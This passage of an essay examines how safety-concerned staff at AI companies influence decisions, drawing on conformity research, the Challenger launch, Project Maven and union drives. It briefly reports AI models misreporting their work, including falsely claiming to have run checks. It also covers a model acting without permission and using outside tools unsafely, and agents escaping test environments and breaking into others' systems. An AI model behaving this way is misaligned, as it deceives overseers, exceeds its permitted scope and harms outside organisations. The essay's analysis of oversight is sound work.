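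Opinion can also move in the other direction. If a tenth of the original 400 lost their worry in the meantime, through argument, habit or the value of their shares, the 36% would drop to 34%. If a tenth of them resigned instead, it would drop to about 35%. The two losses lower the percentage by nearly the same amount, but only the resignations would appear in any record.

A headcount of concerned employees also doesn't show how much influence each one has. Ten on the team that trains the model may affect a decision more than a hundred in sales.

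### Can a minority change a majority's mind?

The concerned staff in the example are always outnumbered, so their influence depends on whether a minority can persuade people whose other colleagues mostly disagree with it. In 1969 the social psychologists Serge Moscovici, Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux published an experiment on this question. They put people in groups of six, with four real participants and two actors, and asked everyone to name the colour of 36 slides, all of which were blue. In some groups both actors called every slide green, while in others they called 24 slides green and 12 blue.

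The teaching notes *Moscovici et al. (1969) Influence of a Consistent Minority* report that, among the study's 172 participants, 8.42% of answers were "green" when the minority of actors was consistent and 1.25% when it was inconsistent. The consistent minority had nearly seven times the effect, though it left more than 90% of answers unchanged.

A colour test afterwards suggested that the participants' perception had shifted along with their answers. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) tested this further by asking people what colour afterimage they saw on a white screen once a slide had gone. Afterimages depend on the colour the eye has registered, so people are unlikely to fake them to please anyone. The afterimages shifted when the actor supposedly spoke for a minority, which the researchers took as evidence of real, private conversion.

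That result has not held up well. Other researchers failed to reproduce it, and *Majority and minority influence using the afterimage paradigm* reports a further attempt with a slide that was unambiguously blue. Afterimages shifted regardless of whether the actor represented a minority or a majority, which suggests that people were looking harder at the slide. These failures concern the afterimage follow-up, not the 1969 finding about spoken answers, but they weaken the claim that minorities change what people privately think while majorities only get them to go along.

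People do go along with majorities. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) repeated Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s, in which one real participant hears five actors give a plainly wrong answer about the length of a line. Participants gave wrong answers 33% of the time, and still did so 25% of the time when they were paid for accuracy. On political statements, 38% went along with the group. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison with the blue slides experiment, but unconcerned teammates probably put more pressure on a newcomer than a couple of worried people elsewhere in the company can.

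*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker, Brackbill and Baronchelli, 2018) reports a more hopeful result, that a committed minority of about 25% could change a group's convention. The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired participants saw the same picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. After each group had settled on one name, the researchers added people instructed to always use the same alternative name. The old name survived when these people made up less than about 25% of the group, but at about 25% or more, most or all of the group switched.

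We can't safely conclude from the naming game that 27.5% would be enough in the dilution example. Players didn't care what the face was called and wanted to match their partners, so each person who switched gave the next a financial reason to switch too. A new employee's belief about AI risk is tied to whether the job feels acceptable and what their shares will be worth, and a colleague's change of mind affects neither. The game's committed minority also never tired, won a promotion or had second thoughts, and we can't expect that of 27.5% of a company.

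Centola and his colleagues expected the threshold to vary with the setting. Later work has shown how much the payoffs matter. In *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments* (2021), James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler had participants weigh the benefits of abandoning a norm against a penalty for being out of step with others. Many groups kept a norm that had become bad for them, but most abandoned it when they were helped to reach a shared understanding of the benefits of change.

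The result may apply better to habits than to beliefs. Asking about failed tests at a launch meeting is partly a convention, because it is awkward when nobody else does it and ordinary when several people do. A quarter of the people in the meeting might well make it ordinary, but no share of the staff can settle whether a failed test is dangerous, because that is a question of fact.

Employees also have advantages that the actors in the colour experiment lacked. They have months to explain themselves and earn trust, and events can prove them right, whereas the actors were wrong about every slide. An employee who had warned that agents might get out of a test environment would have found it much easier to persuade people after July 2026.

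How concerned employees are spread across teams also matters. *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering* describes an experiment with online networks in which seven members of each group held the minority opinion. When the seven were more closely connected to one another, they kept their views for longer and moved the majority further towards their position. Spreading concerned staff thinly across every team, as the argument for mentoring suggests, could therefore backfire if they lose touch with each other. A regular reading group might prevent that, even if it persuades no one outside the group.

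People who have changed their minds may not remember who persuaded them. *Minority Influence*, a review of research on social change, describes how majorities adopt an idea and then often forget the minority that started it. So asking employees where their views on risk came from would probably understate their colleagues' influence.

### When the existing culture is the problem

New hires benefit from the influence of existing staff only if those staff have something worth passing on. David Robinson thinks that at OpenAI they often don't. He worked there for three and a half years, helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He had just resigned when he published *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken* in The Atlantic on October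 3, 2026.

Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026) quotes Robinson as writing that his former colleagues are smart, work hard and "try to make good choices", but he criticises what success has taught them. OpenAI grew by releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appeared, a method it calls iterative deployment. WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026) reports that he told NPR this worked well for chatbots, but that agents which act in the world need far more rigour and redundancy. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as saying that the company's approach to safety still begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He wrote that the moment calls for humility, which doesn't come naturally to people who have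 succeeded through extreme confidence.

Robinson is describing socialisation, though he doesn't use the word. A new engineer at such a company works with capable, decent people who have shipped many models and fixed what went wrong. The newcomer sensibly copies them and learns to expect that the next problem will be fixable too, even if no one argues against caution. If Robinson is right, the problem gets worse as OpenAI gets better at inducting people. That is also why he wanted the debate to "look deeper than specific rules or new laws", a line from the essay quoted in People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*.

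OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. According to Mint, it also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. The pause in training Astra that summer supports part of this. But OpenAI was listing things it does, while Robinson was describing what its people take for granted, and pausing a training run doesn't necessarily make them humbler. Robinson's essay is also one person's account and doesn't measure what new staff believe, and competition between companies could explain much of the haste he attributes to culture.

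One of Robinson's remedies is for AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, and to rely on people who already know how to do that. Some of those people, such as retired airline safety inspectors, would presumably join as new hires. For the remedy to work, they would have to keep the habits they came with and teach them to long-serving colleagues, which is the reverse of the usual direction of influence. In Van Maanen and Schein's terms, the company would have to affirm the identity they brought instead of replacing it.

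Robinson did not manage to change things from inside. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports his view that he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental shift, but that the pace of work made this nearly impossible. People drop mentoring and long conversations first when a launch is two weeks away.

### Reasons and pressure

A critic could fairly ask how this differs from indoctrination. Edgar Schein, Van Maanen's co-author, first studied prisoners whom Communist forces had held during the Korean War, and then noticed parallels with how American corporations took in new graduates, as he recalled in MIT Sloan Management Review. He did not conclude that companies should leave newcomers alone, and in *Organizational Socialization and the Profession of Management* (1968) he warned that people who conform too much to an organisation's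 norms are a danger to it, as are people who don't conform at all.

Schein, as summarised by Epstein, used the term "creative individualism" for a middle course between rejecting all of an organisation's norms and accepting all of them. The newcomer accepts the few norms the organisation can't do without and makes up their own mind about the rest. At an AI company, one of those few might be that anyone who sees a dangerous test result reports it. Agreement with a particular estimate of the chance of human extinction should not be required, because new employees can think the estimate far too high and still be excellent at reporting test results.

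Giving reasons differs from applying pressure mostly in what happens to people who aren't convinced. A mentor is giving reasons if they show a newcomer the logs of an agent escaping its test environment, along with the best argument that the incident was minor, and nothing happens to the newcomer for disagreeing. If a newcomer who disagrees loses invitations, good projects or a friendly performance review, the mentor is applying pressure, even if the mentor's view is sound. The two can look alike from outside because both produce agreement. In Asch's conformity experiments, participants went along with the group's wrong answer a third of the time, although nobody gave them a reason to believe it.

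Concerned staff have a self-interested reason not to pressure new hires. An employee who has merely gone along with the group will go along with a different group after changing teams, and is unlikely to resign over a belief they never really held. To help tell persuasion from compliance, the organiser of a reading group can ask people to write down their views before the discussion, and can assign readings by strong critics of the group's position as often as readings by its supporters. It also helps if a mentor has no say over the newcomer's pay.

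Selecting for agreement is harder to defend than persuading people after they arrive. A hiring panel that passed only people who feared the technology would have much the same fault as one that passed only Bahat's "true believers". The people it hired would be slow to notice when a feared danger had failed to appear, and colleagues elsewhere in the company would learn to discount what they said. In the dilution example, raising the concerned share of recruits from 15% to 32% produces as many concerned employees as persuading a fifth of the other recruits. But the recruits who were persuaded can explain to other sceptics what changed their minds.

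## Raising critical questions inside the company

Persuading colleagues to worry about AI changes nothing until someone questions the people who make decisions. Much of what safety-concerned staff do is ask ordinary questions, such as why a test failed, who has investigated it, and whether the launch date leaves time to check again. An employee can ask these questions without the many supporters that a threat to resign requires, but someone with authority has to hear them and have a reason to answer.

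### From observation to decision

Suppose that three weeks before a new model launches, an engineer reading its logs notices that it sometimes reports having run a check that it never ran. OpenAI found a similar fault in a real model in 2026. The engineer could mention the problem at lunch, and everyone there might agree that it was worrying, but the model would still launch on time.

One odd log is easy to dismiss, so the engineer needs evidence that the problem is common or getting worse. Rerunning 500 tasks might turn up 20 false reports, compared with 5 from the previous model. That is a small test, but it gives a manager a comparison to cite.

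The engineer probably doesn't attend the meeting where the company decides on the launch, so they need an ally who does, such as the head of testing. The ally can put the concern on the agenda, and may also know that another team is already fixing the fault. Where and when the engineer raises the concern matters as much as the ally. A post in a chat channel can get many sympathetic replies without reaching any of the people making the decision, and a meeting is little more use once the company has told customers the launch date.

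At the meeting, a specific request, such as holding the launch until the rate of false reports is back to 1%, is harder to answer vaguely than "Is this model safe?", which invites the reply "We think so." If attendees agree to look into the request, one named person has to be responsible for the work and report back by a set date, or everyone will assume that somebody else is doing it.

Finally, someone should write down the answer and the reasons for it, especially if the answer is no. An executive who has to sign a refusal may think about it longer, and the engineer may find the reasons are good and drop the matter.

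An employee's influence over a decision depends on their role. Anyone can ask a question, but managers are free to ignore it. An adviser's job includes making a recommendation, which the decision-maker has to hear but may reject. Someone with a veto can stop the decision by withholding consent. Job titles and sign-off forms often make it unclear whether someone is an adviser or has a veto. They have a veto if a launch can't go ahead while they object.

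### Why people keep quiet

Employees never raise many of their concerns, even with an ally. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in *Organizational Silence* (2000) that employees throughout an organisation can stay silent about problems most of them know about. Managers dislike negative feedback, and many of them assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. They centralise decisions and react badly to dissent. Employees talk to one another and conclude that speaking up is futile, dangerous or both.

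The paper is theoretical and contains no data. Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin followed it in 2003 with interviews of 40 employees in several industries. Of these, 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. The sample is small, and most people who have worked for a few years could probably recall one such occasion. The most common reason employees gave was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer.

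Employees who think raising concerns is futile need different remedies from those who think it is dangerous. A rule against retaliation does little for someone who expects to be ignored, and having a responsive manager is little reassurance to someone who has watched colleagues lose their jobs. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, some of their former colleagues may have concluded that speaking up is dangerous, whatever the company's reasons were.

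In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Amy Edmondson defined psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or raising an awkward problem. Among 51 teams at a manufacturing company, those with more psychological safety did more to learn from their work, such as seeking feedback and discussing errors, and teams that did more of this performed better. Confidence in the team's abilities did not predict learning once she controlled for psychological safety.

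That is encouraging for a worried team leader, who can make it safer to speak up in one team without waiting for the chief executive to change. But the study shows an association within one company, and teams that are doing well may find it easier to be frank. It also concerns talk inside a team, and an AI safety team can be candid among themselves and still have no effect on a launch.

In her earlier research in hospitals, Edmondson found that units with better leadership reported more medication errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to admit them. Very few internal reports of trouble at an AI company may therefore mean that the company is careful or that its staff are afraid to report problems.

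*Selling Issues to Top Management* (1993), by Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford, argues that middle managers influence which issues top managers attend to. Top managers have time for only a few, so middle managers "sell" theirs, choosing how to frame an issue, whether to raise it in private or in public, and whether to do so alone or with others. The paper is theoretical, and the middle managers it describes have more access to top management than a junior engineer does.

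It seems wiser for the engineer to present the model's false reports as a safety problem first and a commercial problem second. The commercial argument, that customers won't trust a model that lies about its work, may well succeed on its own. But if the sales team shows that customers hardly mind, the engineer will have lost the argument about revenue without having made the one about safety.

Ethan Burris's *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012) found that managers rated employees who challenged existing practice as worse performers than those who spoke up in support of it, and were less willing to back their ideas. This is a problem for safety staff, because a warning against a launch is a challenge even when it is worded politely.

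### The night before the Challenger launch

On the afternoon of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that Challenger was due to launch the next morning in freezing weather. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly to hold back the hot gas. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned management the previous summer, in a memo reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, that without a dedicated team to fix the joint they might lose a flight and the launch pad with it.

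Their concern got much further than most. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Thiokol's representative in Florida, Allan McDonald, asked the Utah office to bring in Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, so that engineers rather than programme managers would make the decision. That evening, the engineers held a teleconference with NASA. As evidence, they had the jet-black grease they had found between the seals after the coldest earlier launch, at 53°F. Lund himself presented their recommendation not to launch below that temperature. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F.

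The NASA managers on the call disliked Thiokol's recommendation. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at the Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was "appalled". Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project there, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might not fly until April under such a rule. But Hardy also said he would not launch against the contractor's recommendation, so at that moment Thiokol could in effect block the launch.

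Thiokol's programme manager, Joe Kilminster, asked for five minutes off the line, but the break lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing, Thompson with a sketch of the joint and Boisjoly with photographs of the soot, until each could see that he wasn't getting through. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision among themselves, and Kilminster went back on the line and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

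The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. Thiokol, the contractor that made its boosters, had first advised against launching. The presidential commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed that position at the urging of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, against the views of its own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. The engineers could only advise their managers, who held the company's veto.

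The burden of proof had also shifted. Normally the contractor had to show that its rocket was ready to launch, but that evening, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that nobody could have proved the seals would fail, because some had held. The evidence before a launch is usually incomplete, so whichever side has to prove its case tends to lose.

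The engineers' evidence did have a gap, because it left out the undamaged flights. Someone on the call mentioned that a launch at 75°F had also left soot, which made temperature look irrelevant. Boisjoly had seen much worse soot after the cold launch, but he was comparing two damaged flights, and he couldn't quantify his concern when the others asked him to. Investigators later included the undamaged flights and found that every launch below 61°F had left signs of heat damage on the O-rings, compared with only four of the 21 launches in warmer weather. That comparison might have been harder to dismiss, though the managers could still have overruled the engineers.

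The argument never reached the most senior officials. Late that night Mulloy spoke to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, about the ships that were to recover the boosters, but did not mention the seals, which he considered a lower-level matter that the teleconference had resolved. McDonald was still arguing for a delay, and was told that his concerns would be passed on "in advisory capacity". The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that they would not have launched if they had had this information. Officials have every reason to say so after a disaster, and the claim can't be tested because they were never told. Thiokol's written recommendation to launch, a single page signed by Kilminster, did not mention the engineers' dissent.

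NASA did not fix this quickly. When it lost another shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, the investigating board (CAIB) expected to find a vigorous safety organisation but found managers who were overconfident and often bureaucratic. NASA's later *Dissenting Opinion Process* requires a "dissenting opinion" to have a sound rationale. The dissenter must also think the disagreement important enough for higher management to review, and must ask for NASA to record and resolve it. "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it" doesn't count. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* adds that the dissenter should want the decision changed for the good of the agency.

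Such a process would have taken the engineers' objection past Mulloy, which might have been enough to stop the launch. But it gives dissenters only a hearing and a written answer, not a veto. Boisjoly accepted that managers may listen to an engineer and then decide otherwise. If every engineer could stop a launch, almost nothing would fly, and the same applies to releasing AI models. A veto is more workable when it covers one defined test and belongs to someone who doesn't report to the people managing the customer relationship.

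### Ten people in a careless company

Thiokol's engineers worked in an industry that expected safety objections, but Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, considers what concerned staff could do at a company that doesn't. Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, which studies how to limit the harm that untrustworthy AI systems could do. He imagines a company that is rushing and claims to take AI risk seriously but does little about it, where about ten employees are seriously worried that its models might act against human intentions.

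These ten have almost no political capital, but they benefit from the looseness of a start-up, where people who simply get on with a task are often left alone. Shlegeris thinks they can get safety measures adopted as long as letting them carry on is less trouble for the company than firing them. The measures must use little computing power and make nobody else's work harder, or colleagues will undo them. The group can do complicated work itself but must keep its requests to others simple. It can also gather concrete evidence of danger, which may win it more support, and use research by the much larger number of worried people outside the company.

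He concludes that ten such people could reduce the risk substantially if they were thoughtful, and that ten is much better than zero. Several people who replied to the post thought he was too optimistic.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that almost anything useful disrupts someone else's work. Even finding out what another team is doing, he said, means bothering someone on it. Another commenter agreed, saying that people in a rushed company stop touching a system once it just about works, and that any change risks breaking it. Shlegeris's side replied that Shah was generalising from Google, whose systems are unusually complicated. Shah said this was possible, but bet that most staff at OpenAI and Anthropic would agree with him that information flows badly. He also accepted that it might be feasible to check some of the company's uses of its own models after the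 fact.

Shlegeris and Shah also disagreed about how much computing power the ten would get. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them having 3% of the company's total. Ten people would be only 1% of 1,000 researchers, but a commenter had argued for the higher figure because some of their projects would also appeal to other teams. Shah guessed 0.3%, because safety staff don't train the biggest models and a careless company would value their work less than anyone else's. He thought even that would allow some useful work. Shlegeris's 3% is about half the share that Anthropic reported for its safety work, which looks generous for a company that doesn't care.

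The replies also raised dangers unrelated to budgets. The company might decide that people worried about AI risk cause trouble and stop hiring them. It might block research that made it look bad. Or, as AI took over more of the work, the company's leaders might move the most advanced project to a small trusted group that included none of the ten.

How much influence the ten would have depends a lot on who they are. Shah doubted that ten safety researchers picked at random would achieve much, and the commenter who had defended the 3% agreed that some of them would need hustle and political savvy, which he thought uncommon in the field. This weakens the argument a good deal, because a careless company is unlikely to attract or keep the best-connected safety researchers. Still, the critics mostly dispute how much the ten could do, and the company remains most likely to agree to requests that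 are easy to grant.

### A promise, a test and a leaked bill

In July 2023 OpenAI gave its new Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The promise was public and specific, and Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, could defend it. On paper, this was far more than the ten employees Shlegeris describes could hope for.

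The pledge was for a fifth of the computing capacity OpenAI had that July, so its share of the total would shrink as the company added more. For example, if OpenAI had 100 units then and tripled its capacity every year (both numbers are invented), the promised 20 units would be 6.7% of the total after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three. A commenter on *Ten people on the inside* made the same point when he guessed that 3% of a company's computing would probably exceed everything OpenAI had promised Superalignment.

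The team apparently never got even that share. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had not delivered it and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. When Leike resigned, he wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team that month. OpenAI had published no schedule for the promise, and nobody outside the company could check whether it was being kept. Sutskever had also lost his board seat by then, which must have made him a weaker ally.

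OpenAI's safety staff had a better result in September 2026, when the company cancelled the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it would also continue a task without asking permission and use outside tools when that was unsafe.

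The tests also showed a trade-off. Digital Trends reported that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to make a model push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. A product manager could have argued that the improvement justified releasing it. Jain explained publicly that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

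Jackson (2026) noted in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the cancellation came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI's managers resisted the same general kind of commercial pressure that Thiokol's managers gave in to.

Nothing public shows that anyone had to fight for the decision. Staff ran a test that was part of their job, the model failed, and the company acted on the result. Executives may have agreed at once. They had other reasons to be careful. OpenAI's agents had been breaking into other organisations' systems for months and, as Jackson pointed out, investors had begun to react badly to talk of unsafe models. A few days earlier, the company had halted training and some other work on its most powerful models because of a separate incident, which Mint reported did not involve GPT-6.1 Astra.

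The case is good evidence that a release test can stop a release. Staff may still have had a lot of influence when they designed the test and argued over what the passing threshold should be, but there is no public account of that. Jackson agreed with OpenAI's decision but was alarmed that the decision was up to OpenAI, because the company could decide differently next time. If executives can withdraw a safety team's veto, it is closer to advice that they have chosen to follow so far.

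Anthropic's leaked draft bill of October 2026 started outside any such procedure. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the draft would let the Commerce Department stop a dangerous model only if it persuaded a federal judge in Washington and a disaster was imminent, with over 50 people dead or badly hurt, or losses above $1 billion. Wiblin added that a stop order would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved its case again.

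People who wanted strong regulation disagreed about Anthropic's leaked draft bill. In Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, one commentator calls the draft "astonishingly bad" and another calls it "pretty reasonable", though weaker in key ways than a bill already before Congress. The second commentator saw a case for limiting emergency powers that a hostile president could abuse. Wiblin opposed the draft but understood the fear of such abuse, given Anthropic's fights with the Trump administration. An Anthropic employee could have been very worried about AI and still have supported the bill.

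Mowshowitz published his criticism on Saturday, October 17, partly so that Anthropic's employees could "look into this and ask questions". Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026) reported that the next day Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said it would update the section on overriding state law. Cimino wanted the section to make clearer that states would keep a role in setting standards for independent evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut a model down. He defended making the government go to court, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Amodei later agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

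It is hard to give staff much credit for the revision because of the order of events. Anthropic promised it within about a day of Mowshowitz's appeal to employees, and Cimino presented it as a reply to public criticism. Employees may have complained that weekend, or executives may have expected them to, but neither is on the public record. The company had already made its concession when Wiblin urged staff on November 3 to say the proposal was bad. He wanted further changes, chiefly that states keep the power to halt a dangerous model themselves.

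Wiblin also complained that Anthropic had promoted the draft privately, which made it very hard for insiders or outsiders to object. The people who test an AI model before its release know that a decision is coming, but a lobbying draft can reach Congress before most of the company has heard of it. Staff who care about policy would do well to ask to comment on such drafts before they go out, which would take the company very little effort.

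### Questions that have changed decisions

Critical questions have worked best when they were about whether a model met a standard the company had already accepted. The GPT-6.1 Astra tests addressed such a question. The board committee's requests for more data worked in a similar way and, by Zico Kolter's account, delayed some OpenAI models. In both cases, the people asking only had to show that a model had missed the standard, or that nobody could yet tell whether it had. They didn't have to convince a sceptical executive that AI might end in catastrophe.

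Objections to specific wording can also partly succeed, because a company can revise a clause quickly. For the draft bill, the objections that demonstrably led to changes were made publicly and came from outside the company. Those changes were minor, and Anthropic kept the court procedure that its critics disliked most.

Requests for a lasting share of resources have done worse. OpenAI's Superalignment team needed the company to keep choosing safety research over other uses of the same chips, and each refusal was too small to make news. Questions about a company's whole direction are harder still, and some can't easily be answered by one company. For example, a company that gave up model designs whose reasoning people can't read could fall behind any rival that kept them.

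This pattern partly reflects what companies find easy to grant, so it isn't a reason for staff to ask only small questions. It does suggest asking large questions early, while the answers can still become standards. The engineer with 20 false reports in 500 tasks has three weeks to persuade a meeting that 4% is too high. If someone had asked six months earlier what rate would stop a launch, before anyone knew which model would fail or whose bonus depended on it, the meeting might have agreed on 2% with little argument.

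## Collective demands within one company: letters, pledges and unions

A manager can put off one engineer who asks for a stricter test more easily than two hundred who sign a letter asking for it. Collecting that many signatures is difficult even when enough people agree, because few want to sign first and nobody knows how many colleagues would follow.

### Why people who agree may not sign

The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed this problem in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will, which is the point where the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. Someone with a threshold of 0 will sign a letter that nobody else has signed, while someone whose visa depends on the job might wait for 80 names.

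Suppose 100 employees can all see who has signed a letter, and each has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must sign before they will. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 signs first. That is enough for the person with threshold 1, their two signatures are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until everyone has signed.

If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still signs, but everyone else is waiting for at least two names and sees only one, so the letter ends with a single signature. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, so a staff survey would find almost no difference between the two groups. Macy and Evtushenko, who revisited the model, credit Granovetter with shifting attention from the average level of interest in a group to its distribution. A letter with few signatures is therefore poor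 evidence that few people agree with it.

The letter could still succeed if the two people who now have a threshold of 2 talk and agree to sign together. Each can then count the other and the first signer, which meets their threshold, and the rest will sign in turn.

Organisers can also keep signatures confidential until a set number of people have signed. Suppose an outsider whom everyone trusts collects the signatures and publishes nothing until there are 60. Anyone with a threshold of 59 or less can sign safely, because their name will appear beside at least 59 others or not at all. Exactly 60 people have such a threshold, so the letter is published with 60 names. The person with a threshold of 60 then signs openly, and so do the remaining 39.

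But if even one of the 60 is on holiday, the outsider has 59 names and publishes none. It would be safer to ask each signer for their own minimum number of names, and to publish the largest group in which everyone's minimum is met. If the person on holiday had a minimum of 30, the outsider could still publish 30 names.

Collecting signatures confidentially also has drawbacks. Respected colleagues can't persuade others by signing early if nobody sees their names, and everyone has to trust whoever holds the list. Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault, uses encryption to reduce the need for that trust and contacts a lawyer only once enough people have named the same person.

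Google's British staff have used a simpler version. Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* promises that Google will never see who signed. The union shares the names only with a public body that checks how much support the union has. Keeping names secret suits a legal process that depends on the number of supporters, but an open letter often persuades executives because of who signed it.

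Visible signatures can also pressure people who disagree to sign, as some OpenAI staff said happened with the November 2023 letter. A confidential list removes much of that pressure, so the number of signatures is a better guide to what people think.

### Project Maven

Google's staff won the best-known collective demand at an AI company in 2018. Google was supplying technology for Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used machine learning to pick out people and objects in drone footage. That spring, about 4,000 of Google's roughly 85,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war" and asked him to cancel the project, and to publish and enforce a policy that Google would never build warfare technology.

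About a dozen employees resigned. Separately, nine engineers refused to build a security feature that Google needed to compete for sensitive military work. On June 1 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Within a week Pichai published AI principles. He ruled out weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, but said Google would keep working with the military in other areas.

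There is better evidence of staff influence here than in most such cases. Greene reportedly told employees that the backlash had been terrible for the company, and leaked emails suggested that managers had expected the work to grow. But Google gave up little, since the contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, when the company's annual revenue was more than $100 billion. Google also finished the contract and kept its other military business, so staff got less than they had asked for.

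The principles seem to have affected at least one larger decision. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles. It also said it lacked some of the required certifications, so the principles may not have been decisive.

In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and a colleague defended the new principles by citing global competition and arguing that democracies should lead in AI. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The reported terms exclude domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human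 oversight and control", but give Google no right to veto the government's decisions (Engadget, *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*). More than 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, but did not stop it.

So the staff won a decision in 2018, but it did not bind the company. Google had written the principles itself and could rewrite them, and no outsider could enforce them. Only the prospect of another revolt protected the pledge, and that prospect had faded. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had weakened their bargaining power. In 2024 Google had also fired 28 people who took part in protests against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026).

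Despite the victory, Maven continued without Google, and the US military has reportedly used it for targeting in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. An AI safety campaign faces the same problem if a rival takes up the work one company drops.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Since the spring of 2026, employees at Google DeepMind's London office have been trying through a union to get the pledge restored. They also want Google to stop supplying AI to the Israeli and US militaries, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. One employee told The National that hundreds of people had signed each of two earlier petitions and that management had ignored both.

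An earlier campaign to unionise Google's British staff grew out of the mass layoffs of 2023, reorganisations and complaints about pay, according to Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched*. Unite and the Communication Workers Union (CWU) took it to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order an employer to recognise (negotiate with) a union. The committee published its documents on the case in November 2025, but six months later Google still had no recognised union in Britain.

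In April 2026, CWU members at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition. Only union members were asked, so the figure shows little about support among the 1,000 or more staff the union would represent. The two unions wrote to Google in early May and gave it ten working days to answer.

Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. Google called this "a standard next step" and said it valued direct dialogue with employees (Reuters, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026). The CWU welcomed the offer and said it expected a formal ballot within months (*Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*, 2026).

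That ballot had still not taken place on December 1, when Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that it would cover 1,200 staff. The union needs more yes votes than no votes, so 301 yes votes would be enough if half the staff took part. The organisers hope more than half will vote.

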